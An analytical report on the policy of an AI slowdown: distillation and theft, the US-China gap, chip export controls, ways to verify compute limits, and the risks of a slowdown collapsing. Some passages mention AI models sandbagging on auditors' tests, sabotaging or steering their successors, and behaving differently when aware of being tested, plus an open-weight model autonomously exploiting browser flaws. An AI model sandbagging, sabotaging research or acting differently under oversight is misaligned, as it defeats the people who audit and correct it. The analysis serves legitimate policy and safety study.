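An AI developer outside an agreement can gain a great deal from the technology of those inside it, whereas the outsider in the pollution example gains nothing from its neighbours' technology. The quickest route is probably distillation, which means sending a stronger model large numbers of questions and training another model on its answers. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an Institute for Progress estimate of how much this helps. American developers had about 16 times as much training compute as Chinese ones, which would imply a lead of about 13 months. Distillation cut that lead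 roughly in half, to 6.5 months. If the lead grows with the logarithm of the compute advantage, distillation helped the followers as much as quadrupling their compute would have.

These figures are rough, and several Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. American companies are making distillation harder. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and developers increasingly hide their models' reasoning, which is some of the most useful material to copy. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* relays a report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek is now struggling with these barriers.

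Theft is rarer but could close the gap at once. A thief who copies a model's weights does not have to train the model. AI Futures Project judges that American companies are far from secure against a determined state, so a rival might have their most dangerous system soon after they build it. The members' research methods are also worth stealing, and are smaller than the weights and easier to carry.

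Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can use its abilities, and no later agreement can recall the copies. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test of GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Working offline and without human help, it attacked six recent versions of the Firefox web browser by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. Each successful attack cost about $1,000. It failed against Chrome, but a better model might succeed. An agreement that kept its members from publishing such models would do little if one outsider kept publishing them, because every other outsider could build on its work.

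Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. A company can forbid departing employees to take code, but they will still remember which experiments failed, and knowing that can save a competitor months. A slowdown could make these moves more common if ambitious researchers leave companies that have accepted limits for companies that have not.

Outsiders also make discoveries of their own. China produced 41 of the world's 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021, while the American figure fell from 64 to 46, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. A slowdown in America would leave outsiders with less to distill or steal, but it would not stop their own research.

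### How far behind China is

Estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones range from almost nothing to about nine months, mainly because they measure different things. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", according to Business Today. The index relied on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. In March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464. That 39-point difference means that people prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Arena scores are a fair measure of how pleasant a chatbot is to use, but most people's questions are too easy to reveal which model could automate AI research.

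The gap is larger on harder tests. The US testing body CAISI examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in five areas and placed it about level with GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI thinks the gap is widening, while an independent index from the firm Artificial Analysis showed it holding steady. CAISI may have a political interest in the result, but Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, found a similar gap in October, when the best open-weight model matched closed models from six to seven months earlier on cybersecurity.

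The lag may now be growing. In September the software organisation Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were three to six months behind the frontier, and Tom's Hardware reports that defences against distillation and new chip restrictions could widen the gap to nine months. By November, the leading Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index and the leading American model scored 65, although a recent change in the index accounts for part of the difference.

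A gap of six to nine months matters commercially, but it doesn't give an agreement much protection. If an American company built a model too dangerous to release and withheld it, a comparable model might be free to download within a year. Calendar months could also be misleading during a takeoff, because if automated AI research tripled the pace of progress, a six-month lead would represent as much progress as eighteen months do now.

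### The compute gap

China is much further behind in chips than in models. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI examined one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. They counted rooftop cooling units in satellite photographs to work out how much heat, and therefore how much electricity, the buildings could handle, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. Three of four suitable buildings appeared to be working. Together these held about 113,000 Huawei chips, with the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, the standard unit of comparison.

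Huawei's Horinger data centre is estimated to have about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The 90% range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, and the top of that range would be about 12% of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

China's main obstacle is making enough good chips, since it has plenty of electricity. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI expects that in 2028 Huawei will have one eleventh as much usable memory as Nvidia and get one ninth as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its total output would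 be about 1% of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

This large compute gap has not guaranteed a lead of years, partly because of copying and partly because Chinese companies use chips outside China. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the foreign capacity they rent in 2026 at the equivalent of a million H100s, or about twelve times Horinger's capacity. Smugglers also bring chips into China. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia.

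### Would slowing down let China win?

The most common objection to an American slowdown is that China would not join it. If the American lead is about six months and American companies pause for a year, Chinese companies could be ahead by the end, perhaps with weaker safeguards and a government that wants AI for military use. The United States would have given up its lead without making anyone safer. In an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times, Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, says that treating the competition as an arms race discourages collaboration. A White House that sees the competition as an arms race has little reason to test whether China would slow down too.

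AI Futures Project argues that if American companies slowed down, China would too, because its companies depend on the American ones they follow. It estimates that the United States leads by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. That would mean followers move at roughly half their usual speed when they have nothing new to copy. If so, an American slowdown of a few months would be fairly safe, and American companies could speed up again if China came close to overtaking them.

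The weak point is the assumption that Chinese companies would slow to half speed without American models to learn from. At 80% of their present pace, they would close a six-month gap in seven and a half months. The Institute for Progress's estimate that distillation halves the lead makes the lower speed plausible, but nobody has seen what happens when the most advanced models stop improving. Speeding up in time would also require American intelligence agencies to notice China's progress, which is harder if some of it is covert.

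If China can steal each new American model within weeks, racing ahead gives China stronger models than it could build itself and does not preserve the American lead. AI Futures Project argues that companies that slowed down while urgently improving their security might have a larger lead when AI passes human ability. This seems right if they use the time to improve security, but a limit on capabilities alone would not make them do that.

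Both sides accept that the US can't hold back indefinitely unless China does too. AI Futures Project thinks domestic limits could gain a year or so, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. The dispute is mostly about whether to use a short lead for safety before knowing if China will follow. A moderate slowdown is easier to defend than a full pause because it uses up the lead more gradually. Amodei similarly writes that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage.

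### What chip controls contribute

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* explains that the restrictions are meant to limit advanced AI more than the chip trade itself. Enforcement has had serious gaps. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about three million chip components for Huawei, which had ordered them through another company. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that their combined computing power equals about a million H100s, far more than smugglers had supplied.

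The US government then changed its chip export policy several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, but nobody enforced it. That April the Trump administration began requiring a licence even for the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, and it revised part of its policy in January 2026, according to OKDiario's *Bajo tierra, en cuevas, y entrenando también inteligencia artificial para robots*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned against allowing sales of the stronger H200. Selling China three million of them in 2026 would give it more computing power than its own factories could supply until at least 2028.

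The latest change came in November 2026, when BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in other countries' data centres. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre that will give a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s, which is less than 1% of Horinger. The rule also applies to companies based in Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes.

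National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad are also covered if the data centre starts serving such customers. Exporters must check who owns a data centre's customers and get licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) notes an exception for systems that recommend products or videos, which companies could exploit by mislabelling their work.

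The rule had effects within weeks. Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu allegedly postponed releases because it didn't have enough chips. *China's Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), which draws on Reuters, reports that Tencent had planned to spend at least $4.2 billion on Nvidia chips and services in 2027 and is considering moving up to half of that to Chinese suppliers. Those suppliers can't meet the demand, so Chinese cloud companies will probably invest less in AI overall. Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

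This helps an agreement among American companies because it slows the most important outsiders, so members lose less by waiting.

### Why the same controls could keep China out

A penalty encourages an outsider to join only if joining ends the penalty. In the ten-actor example, a penalty of 3 that applies only to outsiders makes membership attractive. If the fifth actor faces the penalty whether it joins or not, both of its payoffs drop by 3 and it still prefers to stay out. Today's US chip controls on China resemble the second case, because the US government has not offered to lift them in return for limits on AI. The Chinese government could see an American proposal for both countries to slow down as an attempt to make a temporary US lead permanent.

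The United States has traded access to chips, but not for joining an AI agreement. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said resuming Nvidia's sales to China had been necessary to restart Chinese shipments of essential industrial materials. After so many reversals in US export policy, China would have reason to doubt any promise of a steady chip supply.

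The controls also push China to rely less on American chips. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, citing Reuters, reports that Beijing has told new data centres that receive state money to use only Chinese AI chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reported in 2025 that Chinese chips had begun to run popular models and even train some. SemiAnalysis found at the time that Huawei's chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model and that DeepSeek still ran most requests on Western hardware. By December 2026, DeepSeek was using Huawei's newest chips to serve V4.1 Flash to customers, and it published the code for doing so.

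China would probably have sought its own chips anyway, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. American leverage should therefore last several more years, but it will weaken as Chinese production grows, which is a reason to make an offer while the chips are still scarce.

The Institute for Progress recommends tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and government help against distillation, but also joint work with China on guidelines for rapid AI progress. The restrictions conflict less with the joint work if Washington says in advance which ones it would relax and what it would want in return.

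What a country is offered for joining an agreement would have to match what it gives up. Amodei ranks four possible agreements with authoritarian governments from most to least feasible: a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; testing models before release; a speed limit on AI that improves itself; and a general slowdown. A ban on the worst uses may need no inducement, because a country gains from keeping such weapons away from its own criminals whatever its rivals do. Under a speed limit, China would have to accept second place for longer, and a supply of American chips might be fair compensation. But those chips would also make cheating easier, so Washington could sensibly offer them only if it could reliably see how China used them.

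## Checking whether limits are kept

How well anyone can check an agreement depends on what it limits. An inspector can count chips fairly easily, but it is much harder to tell whether an experiment makes AI safer or more capable. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed four ways for the US government to pace its own companies: a pause, minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, a ban on using recent models for AI research, and a cap on risk. All four would work best with auditors inside the companies who have roughly the same access as employees.

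### A pause

The simplest rule is that companies stop improving their best models, including those they use only internally. The government could enforce this by allowing companies to use compute only to serve existing models to customers, and requiring them to leave the rest idle. An auditor would then check whether any chips were doing something else. Any training run would be a breach, so there would be little to dispute.

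AI developers could still make progress during a pause. Engineers could keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models, and a company could build up training data to use as soon as the pause ended. A total ban would also stop safety research that needs compute, and an exception for safety would force the auditor to judge what each experiment was for. The AI Futures Project therefore treats a pause as a stopgap.

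### Minimum shares of compute

The second option lets research on making AI more capable continue with a small share of a company's compute. The company would have to use at least 70% of its compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes, which leaves 5% for capabilities research. If it had the equivalent of a million H100s, that 5% would be 50,000.

Safety research also produces ways to make AI more capable, and the AI Futures Project assumes that this adds another 5%. That makes the effective share 10%, compared with 50% for racing companies in Gan's model. But compute doubles every six months in that model, so after about 14 months, 10% of the company's compute would equal 50% of what it had at the start. The government would have to keep raising the minimum shares to keep research limited.

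The auditor's hardest job is confirming that the 70% serves customers. If a company secretly used 50,000 of those 700,000 chips for its own research, it would double the number of chips it has for private research, and an auditor whose estimate of customer use was off by 7% could miss the breach. A customer might also generate training data and sell it to the company, so the proposal would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

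For the 25%, the auditor would rely mostly on publication instead of its own judgement. A company that used these chips to make AI more capable would pay the full cost and share the results with every competitor, so it would have little reason to try. However, it might also keep its best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less useful. The AI Futures Project would allow some secrets, such as a model's architecture, and let researchers ask the auditors to allow others. It would start with a share of about 5%, so that companies could do little harm even if they misused all of it.

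Auditors would also test the companies' internal models to see whether the shares were slowing progress enough. A company could train a model to do badly on these tests, but auditors could look for signs of this and train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

### A ban on using recent models for AI research

Under the third option, a company could use an AI model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. Anthropic's voluntary wait, by comparison, is 14 days.

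An auditor can check a model's completion date fairly easily, but deciding what counts as AI research is harder. Using a new model to design training experiments plainly counts and using it to repair the payroll system plainly doesn't, but using it to repair the software that runs training experiments is less clear. A company could get a lot of useful work done through such unclear cases. Exceptions for safety testing would make the rule less burdensome, but companies could mislabel other work as safety testing.

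The delay would keep the newest models from helping to build their successors, which they might otherwise sabotage or steer towards their own goals. The public would also get new models before the companies' own researchers could use them, whereas now the researchers usually get them first. If AI hardly speeds up research, the rule would do little to slow companies' research, so people who doubt that a fast takeoff is coming have less reason to oppose it.

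### A cap on assessed risk

The fourth option limits danger directly. Several outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work over the coming months would lead to an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would cap the weighted average of their estimates at, for example, 1% a month. The AI Futures Project considers this the best option if the assessors do it well. This option rewards a company for withdrawing a model that misbehaves, or for choosing a safer method that needs ten times as much compute, while the other options mainly reward going slowly.

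A 1% chance of disaster each month is a very high risk. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and 1% a month is about 14,000 times that hourly rate. The risk also accumulates. If three companies each stay at the cap, the chance of disaster is 42% over 18 months and 60% over 30 months, so a cap that lengthens the takeoff also has to be stricter.

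Assessors in this system see almost everything, but they may disagree about what it means. If one puts a company's risk at 0.2% and another at 5%, the average is 2.6% and the company must change course. But if the government gives the first assessor nearly all the weight, the company passes. Companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. Corruption is easier to expose when the rule concerns the number of chips a company uses.

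The AI Futures Project also prefers the risk cap because it slows companies late in the takeoff, when the danger is greatest, while fixed compute shares cause most of their delay earlier. However, in Gan's simulation, if a foreign rival keeps racing, the risk cap and the ban on recent models both lower the leading country's own risk but raise the world's, because the rival catches up when AI is already very capable. Compute shares spread the delay more evenly. The best rule for American companies may therefore depend on whether China slows down too.

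### How better methods weaken a compute limit

A fixed limit on training compute becomes less effective as developers learn to do more with the same amount. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes banning training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitoring those above 10^22. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the ban would begin below the scale of existing models. But if better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year (a rate chosen for illustration), a legal run could match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months.

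Governments could respond by lowering the threshold, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller projects. The draft agreement bans groups of more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. A group of 16, the largest allowed, would need about four years to perform 10^24 operations at half its peak speed. After two years of the same improvement in methods, it could train an equally capable model in about five months. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* acknowledges that rivals who distrust each other could not verify a deal at all once university-scale equipment was enough to train a dangerous AI.

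Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms. Inspectors would struggle to enforce this, because they can't find a new idea by inspecting a data centre. *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of a joint slowdown by the United States and China, takes nearly the opposite approach and makes AI research public so that neither country can advance in secret. In the discussion that followed the scenario's announcement, one reader wanted to limit what researchers could tell one another, arguing that they would probably discover and publish a method that made superhuman AI possible on modest hardware. Someone defending the scenario warned that such limits would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. Another reader pointed out that if only the two governments knew of such a method, each could use it without the other finding out. Secrecy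 might delay the discovery of such a method, but it would not make an agreement easier to check after the discovery.

### How growing compute shortens the time to respond

Even if AI methods did not improve, a pause would become harder to police as countries installed more chips. Gan considers two countries that have both paused, with one six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. If it resumes a year into the pause, it has more chips and needs only 8.6 months. Inspectors who take ten months to discover the cheating would be in time in the first case but too late in the second.

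The monitoring needed to deter the follower is

m = ξ/w

Here *w* is the number of months it needs to catch up, and *m* is the rate at which inspectors would discover ongoing cheating. The term ξ measures how tempting it is to cheat. Gan sets it at 0.383, which gives these results:

| Months into the pause | Months needed to catch up | Discoveries per month needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 |
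| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 |
| 18.9 | 6.9 | 0.056 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 |

In the example, neither country gains enough from the pause to justify the cost of a rate above 0.056, so the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost would prevent it from starting. If both countries also did the same amount of safety research and could prove it, the pause would last 25.5 months. The pause in *AI 2040* is meant to last five years.

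Deterring cheating also takes less monitoring than reliably catching it. At the start of the pause, monitoring at a rate of 0.032 would make cheating a bad bet for the follower, but it would catch only 32% of attempts in time. Cutting the chance of a successful cheat from about 68% to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, more than three times what the countries would pay for.

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so the 18.9 months is not a forecast. The example also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself, because the original leader would still reach the end of the takeoff first. But whatever the numbers, if chips accumulate during a pause, inspectors must either work faster each year or stop the accumulation.

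### Perplexity as a yardstick

A limit on what models can do would not weaken as methods improved. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies base common limits partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A METR employee quoted by thezvi thought this was a better basis than compute alone because it reflects gains in efficiency. An auditor could give every company's model the same unseen text and compare the scores.

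Pachocki himself listed several weaknesses of perplexity, which Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reproduces. Companies train on different data and use different test texts, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. It also misses the large gains from letting a model reason before it answers.

Nobody knows the lowest possible score, but it must be above zero because some text is unpredictable. Suppose a model improves from 0.76 to 0.68. If the lowest possible score is 0.60, the model has removed half of its avoidable error, but if the lowest is 0.30, it has removed only about a sixth. The same improvement in score could therefore be a large advance or a small one, and Pachocki expects small improvements to matter more as models approach the minimum.

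Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own scores and called the measure an excellent research tool, but argued that as a limit it would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which it does not measure. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief said that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, and Google DeepMind researchers said that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

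OpenAI's history supports Kaplan, because a limit just below GPT-4's score would have permitted most of the progress up to GPT-5.2. An auditor could partly solve the comparison problem by choosing a secret test text and measuring prediction per character, so that differences in how models divide up text would not matter. But a company could still stay within the limit by training on less text of the kind it expected in the test.

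The two companies disagree less than the dispute suggests. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* recommends using perplexity alongside other evaluations, and Kaplan offered to work on shared measures. Perplexity seems much more useful as an early warning that a new base model needs closer study than as the only measure for deciding whether a company may continue.

Keeping limits would also require agreement on when a company may go beyond one. OpenAI wants the first test to be whether people can still monitor the model. Pachocki suggested that companies might first need a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to get worse as models become more aware of being tested. He did not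 name a first limit or a date for one.

### Finding the chips

Checks between countries need to be stronger than checks on companies. Auditors backed by their own government can question a company's staff and protect whistleblowers, but a foreign state can control the building, staff and equipment that inspectors see. The AI Futures Project thinks that if two countries had to pause without preparation, each might have to switch off most of its AI chips, because nobody could yet verify a looser limit.

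In *AI 2040*, the two governments first take joint control of new chips, then locate the existing ones, and finally move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can inspect. The first step is the easiest because few factories make advanced chips. UN science advisers (2025) estimate that TSMC makes about 90% of them. To find existing chips, inspectors would start with the largest data centres, which are hard to hide, and trace the rest through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips.

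The history of export controls is less encouraging. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of the country's AI compute, which would put China's total at about two million H100 equivalents. Inspectors are supposed to miss 1.5% of that total, or only 30,000. Outsiders' uncertainty about smuggled chips is about 1.3 million, more than forty times as large.

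The comparison is a little unfair, because an agreement would give inspectors records and access that export officials lack. Chips smuggled by 2025 will also be a much smaller share of the total in a few years. But the 98.5% estimate depends on both governments helping with the search, and a government planning to cheat would help selectively.

### Seeing what the chips are doing

Inspectors who have found a data centre still need to know whether its chips are running existing models for customers or training a new one. One method is to limit how fast the chips can exchange data, because training across many chips requires constant sharing of results, while small groups of chips can run models for customers largely on their own. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits separated the two kinds of work. Inspectors would not have to read any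 of the data, which makes the method easier for a secretive government to accept.

A more thorough method records the data going in and out of the cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every data cable that enters the building. The device computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The auditor keeps the fingerprints and can later demand the original data from any moment for a confidential check. If the data do not match the fingerprint, someone has tampered with them.

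Auditors would need to check only a sample of records. If a forbidden training run left traces in 500 separate records, auditors who checked a random 1% of all records would have a 99% chance of examining at least one trace, though they would still have to recognise it as evidence of training.

None of this works unless the equipment is in the right place. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* requires guards, access controls and inspection of the wiring, so that neither country has to trust the other's chips. Engineers have built prototypes of the cable devices, and the full technology should take one or two years, according to Astral Codex Ten. In their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, Rodriguez and Cox put the initial cost at a few billion dollars, plus perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the price of each new data centre. That is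 cheap by the industry's standards, so the delay is a bigger obstacle than the cost.

### Could a secret project succeed?

Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that a country using only the hidden 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Gan's formulas for compute and research allow a rough check. If a full-speed project would finish its takeoff in 18 months, a secret project that starts with 1.5% of that compute and never gets another chip would take about 21 years. If its hidden supply doubles every six months, it would take four years. Controlling new chips therefore matters more than finding every existing one. Stolen or published methods would shorten both times.

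*AI 2040* puts the chance that a secret Chinese project would succeed at less than 10%, because the project would have to both stay hidden and advance fast enough, and concludes that China would not try. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China might gain even if the project failed, since signing the agreement would slow America down. This is a good objection to relying on the 10% estimate. China's open projects would slow down too, but a country that is behind may welcome that trade. In that case, cheating is deterred mainly by what a country would lose if inspectors discovered it.

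### Judging the evidence and acting on it

American officials who assessed verification of the START nuclear treaty separated three tasks: collecting information, deciding whether a violation mattered, and responding in time. Devices and inspectors help mostly with collecting information. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the scenario's "trustless" system still requires much trust. Each country must accept the other's first declaration of its chips, the inspectors, the rules for classifying work and the body that settles disputes. It must also trust the other side not to use inspections for spying. Proof of a violation gives neither government a reason to stay in the agreement once its leaders or its relative power have changed.

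False alarms would make these judgements harder. Suppose inspectors monitor 100 data centres, and each has a 1% chance every month of producing a suspicious reading by accident. The inspectors would get about one false alarm a month. If real cheating happened once in five years, there would be about 60 false alarms for every true one, and officials who wanted to keep the agreement could dismiss the true one as another accident.

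Gan's model leaves this difficulty out because it assumes that every discovery of cheating is correct and public, but it shows why a government might fail to act on good evidence. In the model's example, resuming development after the other side cheats recovers a strategic position worth 1.2 and adds 0.8 in costs and danger, so the threat to resume is believable. If the added costs and danger came to 1.5, the government would do better to stay paused, and a rival that knew this could cheat openly.

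Baker (2023) is more hopeful in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, concluding from the nuclear record that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable problems of checking an AI agreement would be no worse than those governments have managed before. The preparations would have to include rules for responding as well as equipment. For instance, two governments could agree that if one side's data centre is missing three days of records, the other side may inspect it immediately, and may resume training if the inspection is refused. A fixed rule like this leaves less room for excuses, but it could also let a minor fault, such as a broken cable, end the agreement.

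## What happens if a long slowdown collapses

A slowdown that fails halfway could leave the world in more danger than no slowdown at all. While the limits last, factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods. If the limits then disappear, developers can use all the accumulated chips and methods at once. This stock of unused compute and methods is called an overhang, and it would probably be largest after a long and otherwise successful pause. The most detailed argument about it concerns a proposal for the United States and China to delay superintelligence by ten years.

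### AI 2040: Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year story about what the group thinks governments should do. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can delay superintelligence until the world is ready, but can't prevent it for good. In the story, companies would have built superintelligence in 2030, but a deal between Washington and Beijing postpones it to 2040.

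Daniel Kokotajlo described the plan's four principles in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox. Governments would prevent an intelligence explosion, in which automated AI research keeps speeding itself up, so that AI improved at a more ordinary pace each year. Companies would publish how they train their models, but customers' conversations would stay private. Other companies and countries could then catch up, which would keep a few people from controlling all the strongest systems. If the deal failed, each side could destroy the compute that the other had built since signing it.

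After a short shutdown, development resumes in January 2030 under a shared ceiling on capabilities, which both governments raise at the same rate. AI reaches the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s. The governments hold it there for about five years while these systems, confined to guarded data centres, help people work out how to make a superintelligence safe. Meanwhile, the economy roughly doubles every year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs.

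Going too slowly is a concern, as is going too fast, because agreements between rivals seldom last. Astral Codex Ten gives two examples. Russia and the United States maintained nuclear limits for decades, but their last treaty broke down in 2023 over Ukraine and expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran held for little more than two years.

Plan A puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5% to 20%. Friedman reports its estimate that, once signed, the deal would have a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk were constant, it would be about 6% a year, or 18% over the first three years. So even the plan's supporters have to care a great deal about what a collapse would look like.

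### How fast a race could restart

Tom Davidson thinks the collapse of a long slowdown could be worse than never signing an agreement. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with dry wood.

If the slowdown collapses, the resulting intelligence explosion would be fueled mostly by the compute that had built up. Under the plan, the world's compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, for a total increase of roughly 100-fold. It grows fivefold again in the following year and then by about 60% a year until 2040, for roughly another 100-fold increase. Davidson assumes that each tenfold rise in compute makes an intelligence explosion five times faster. By 2033, after two tenfold rises, the explosion would be 5² = 25 times faster, and a year of progress would take about two weeks. By 2040,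 after four tenfold rises, it would be 5⁴ = 625 times faster, and the same year of progress would take 14 hours.

The result is sensitive to the factor of five. In AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, the group's best guess is that cutting compute tenfold makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. Applying those figures in the other direction gives the following times for what would once have been a year of progress:

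| Gain in speed per tenfold rise in compute | If the deal fails in 2033 | If the deal fails in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5 | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8 | 6 days | 2 hours |

Gan's economic model falls slightly below this range. It assumes that quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research, so a tenfold increase in compute multiplies that pace by 3.2.

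All of these are long extrapolations, and the shortest times are hard to believe. A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* on LessWrong pointed out that some steps take time however many chips a developer has, such as an experiment that needs a week to give a result. Suppose that 5% of the original year, or 18 days, consists of waiting that chips can't shorten. On Davidson's figures, the year would then shrink to about 32 days in 2033 and 19 days in 2040, so the second hundredfold increase in compute would matter much less. Nineteen days would still give two governments very little time to discover a breach, argue about it and agree on a response.

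Davidson accepts that his objection should trouble pessimists less than optimists. Someone who thinks an ordinary takeoff would almost certainly kill everyone loses little if a collapse makes takeoff faster. But without the plan, a shortage of chips might have prevented an intelligence explosion altogether, in which case the plan would create a new danger.

Whether a deal reduces the risk of catastrophe depends on the risk without one and the risk after a collapse. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of catastrophe is 10% without a deal and 2% if a deal lasts, and that the authors' 48% is the chance of collapse. The deal then does more harm than good if a collapse would raise the chance of catastrophe above about 19%. But if the chance without a deal is 75%, signing is better even if every collapse ends in catastrophe.

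### Banned methods and new competitors

The overhang includes training methods as well as compute. Under the plan, companies may look for new methods but must publish them, and the participating governments then decide which ones are too dangerous to use. Anyone could still read the banned methods. A government or company that decided to cheat could start with several years of other people's discoveries, many of which nobody had been allowed to try at full scale. Getting them to work could still take a while.

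One of the plan's aims is for more companies and countries to reach the frontier, so by the late 2030s many more of them would have the chips and knowledge for a very fast intelligence explosion. That would make it more likely that at least one of them cheated.

Fear that a rival is cheating could make a government more likely to cheat. If one secret project could reach superintelligence within a week or two, a government that suspected a rival of starting one would have a strong reason to start its own, even if the suspicion was wrong.

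### Mutually assured compute destruction

The authors knew about the overhang before they published, partly because Davidson had raised it when he read a draft. They propose making the new compute easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country could then destroy the other's data centres without bloodshed or a world war. The chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving coded permission from the rival. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after the mutually assured destruction that is supposed to deter nuclear war.

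Each country would keep in storage, out of its rival's reach, about as much compute as it had before the deal. Destroying the rest should therefore return both to roughly their original amount of compute, but it would not erase the research published during the slowdown. A race that restarted in 2040 would begin with about as many chips as in 2030 and ten more years of methods.

The threat only works if a government notices a breach quickly. If confirming a breach takes three days and a year's progress takes two weeks, the cheat will have made about ten weeks' worth of progress by then. If a year's progress takes 14 hours, the cheat will have finished it more than two days earlier. A careful cheat would also keep copying its model and research results out of the data centres, so it could continue elsewhere after losing the data centres.

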